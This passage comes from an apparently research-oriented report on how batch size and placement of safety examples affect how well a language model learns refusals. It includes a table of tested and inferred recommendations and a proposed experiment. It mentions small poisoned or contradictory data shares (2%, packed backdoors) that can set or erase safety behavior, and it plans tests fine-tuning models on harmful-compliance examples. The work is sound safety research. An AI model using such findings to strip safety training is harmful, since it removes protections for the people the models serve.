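Two percent of a fine-tuning set can determine a model's behavior when the other 98% fits either interpretation. A small set of safety examples could have the same effect if the ordinary data doesn't contradict them. Baines and colleagues didn't compare batch sizes, so their result doesn't show whether 164 examples would be enough in very large batches.

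### Before or after the batch size grows

Many developers increase the batch size during pretraining, so the timing of safety data also affects how many steps it gets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, worked out when to make the increase if the amount of data is fixed. In their theory, the loss above its minimum at time t is roughly

t^(−s) + ησ² ∫₀ᵗ K(t − τ)/b(τ) dτ,

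where t is the learning rate η times the number of steps, b(τ) is the batch size at time τ, and σ² is the noise in the data. The function K shrinks as noise from earlier steps fades. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and it falls more slowly on harder tasks, where s is small. A small batch allows more steps and so reduces the first term, while a large batch reduces the second.

The best schedule raises the batch size throughout training on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it keeps the batch small for most of training and raises it near the end. This is because noise from earlier small batches fades quickly, while updates lost to large batches early on are hard to make up. In tests on language models, a run that switched from a small batch to a large one soon matched the loss of a run that had used the large batch for the same number of steps, even though the switched run had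 used less data. For a 200-million-parameter model, the best time to switch was after about 70% of the tokens. Later switches also beat earlier ones in a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

Suppose the planning example used batches of 128 for the first 70,000 examples and 1,024 for the last 30,000, with a constant learning rate, giving 547 small-batch steps and 29 large-batch ones. About 460 steps would contain safety examples if they all came before the switch, but only 29 would if they all came after it. In the second case, plain gradient descent would move the one-parameter model an eighth as far as in the first. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size would remove that difference in movement.

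Later training can erase what a model learns from safety data placed early, so placing the data shortly before the switch may be a good compromise. There it still gets many steps, and only 29 follow. This is an inference from the theory, which assumes plain gradient descent, a constant learning rate and the same mixture throughout, and considers only average loss.

### Tested and inferred recommendations

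No study has tested any of these recommendations on refusals at very large batch sizes. The table shows which ones have some evidence from safety data and which rest on other data or on calculation.

| Recommendation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mix ordinary requests into a safety phase | Tested on safety data | Zhao and colleagues' comparison of shares |
| Put safety data in a late phase if the total is limited | Tested on safety data | Tice and colleagues' comparison of stages |
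| Keep contradictory examples out of later training | Tested on a fictional charter | Baines and colleagues' 164 examples |
| Shuffle well enough to avoid clumps | Tested on other data | Cell classifiers and packed backdoors |
| Prefer repetition to weighting when batches are small | Tested on other data | Li and colleagues' translation models |
| Use a smaller batch for the safety phase | Inferred | Step counts |
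| Place safety data before a late increase in batch size | Inferred | Wang and colleagues' theory |

### A minimal experiment

A fairly small experiment could test whether large batches make refusals harder to learn. It should start from a pretrained model that does not yet refuse, because the existing batch-size comparisons used models that already refused. Each training set would have 100,000 examples, including 0, 100 or 1,000 safety examples split evenly between refusals and demonstrations of honesty. The ordinary data should include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The batch sizes would be 128, 1,024 and 8,192.

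In one arm, every model trains on the same examples for one epoch. In the other, every model takes 98 steps, so the smallest batch covers about an eighth of the data and the largest goes through it about eight times. The two arms share their runs at batch size 1,024, which leaves 15 combinations. Each combination needs one run at each of five learning rates and two extra runs at the best rate, for a total of 105 runs.

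For the larger batches, the researchers should test learning rates from the best one at batch size 128 up to that rate scaled in proportion to batch size, which is 64 times higher at 8,192. They should choose the best rate twice, once by average loss and once by performance on separate safety examples. If the two choices differ, the ordinary practice of tuning by average loss is part of the problem.

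The two arms would help separate the possible causes:

- If the large batch matches the small one in the first arm at its best learning rate, the problem in earlier experiments was probably undertraining.
- If it does worse in the first arm but catches up in the second, it needs more steps or more repetitions. Repeating the second arm with new safety examples in place of repeated ones would help show which.
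- If it does worse in both arms, despite seeing far more safety examples in the second, averaging itself may be the cause.

The researchers should test each model on harmful requests of kinds that were not in the training data, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and questions with false premises or no known answer. About 1,000 prompts of each type would keep the standard error of each rate below 1.6 percentage points. To measure how well the safety behavior lasts, the researchers should then fine-tune copies of each model on mathematics problems, once without conflicting examples and once with 2% of the examples showing compliance with harmful requests. This fine-tuning should use the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps for every model, so that differences in forgetting come from the original training.
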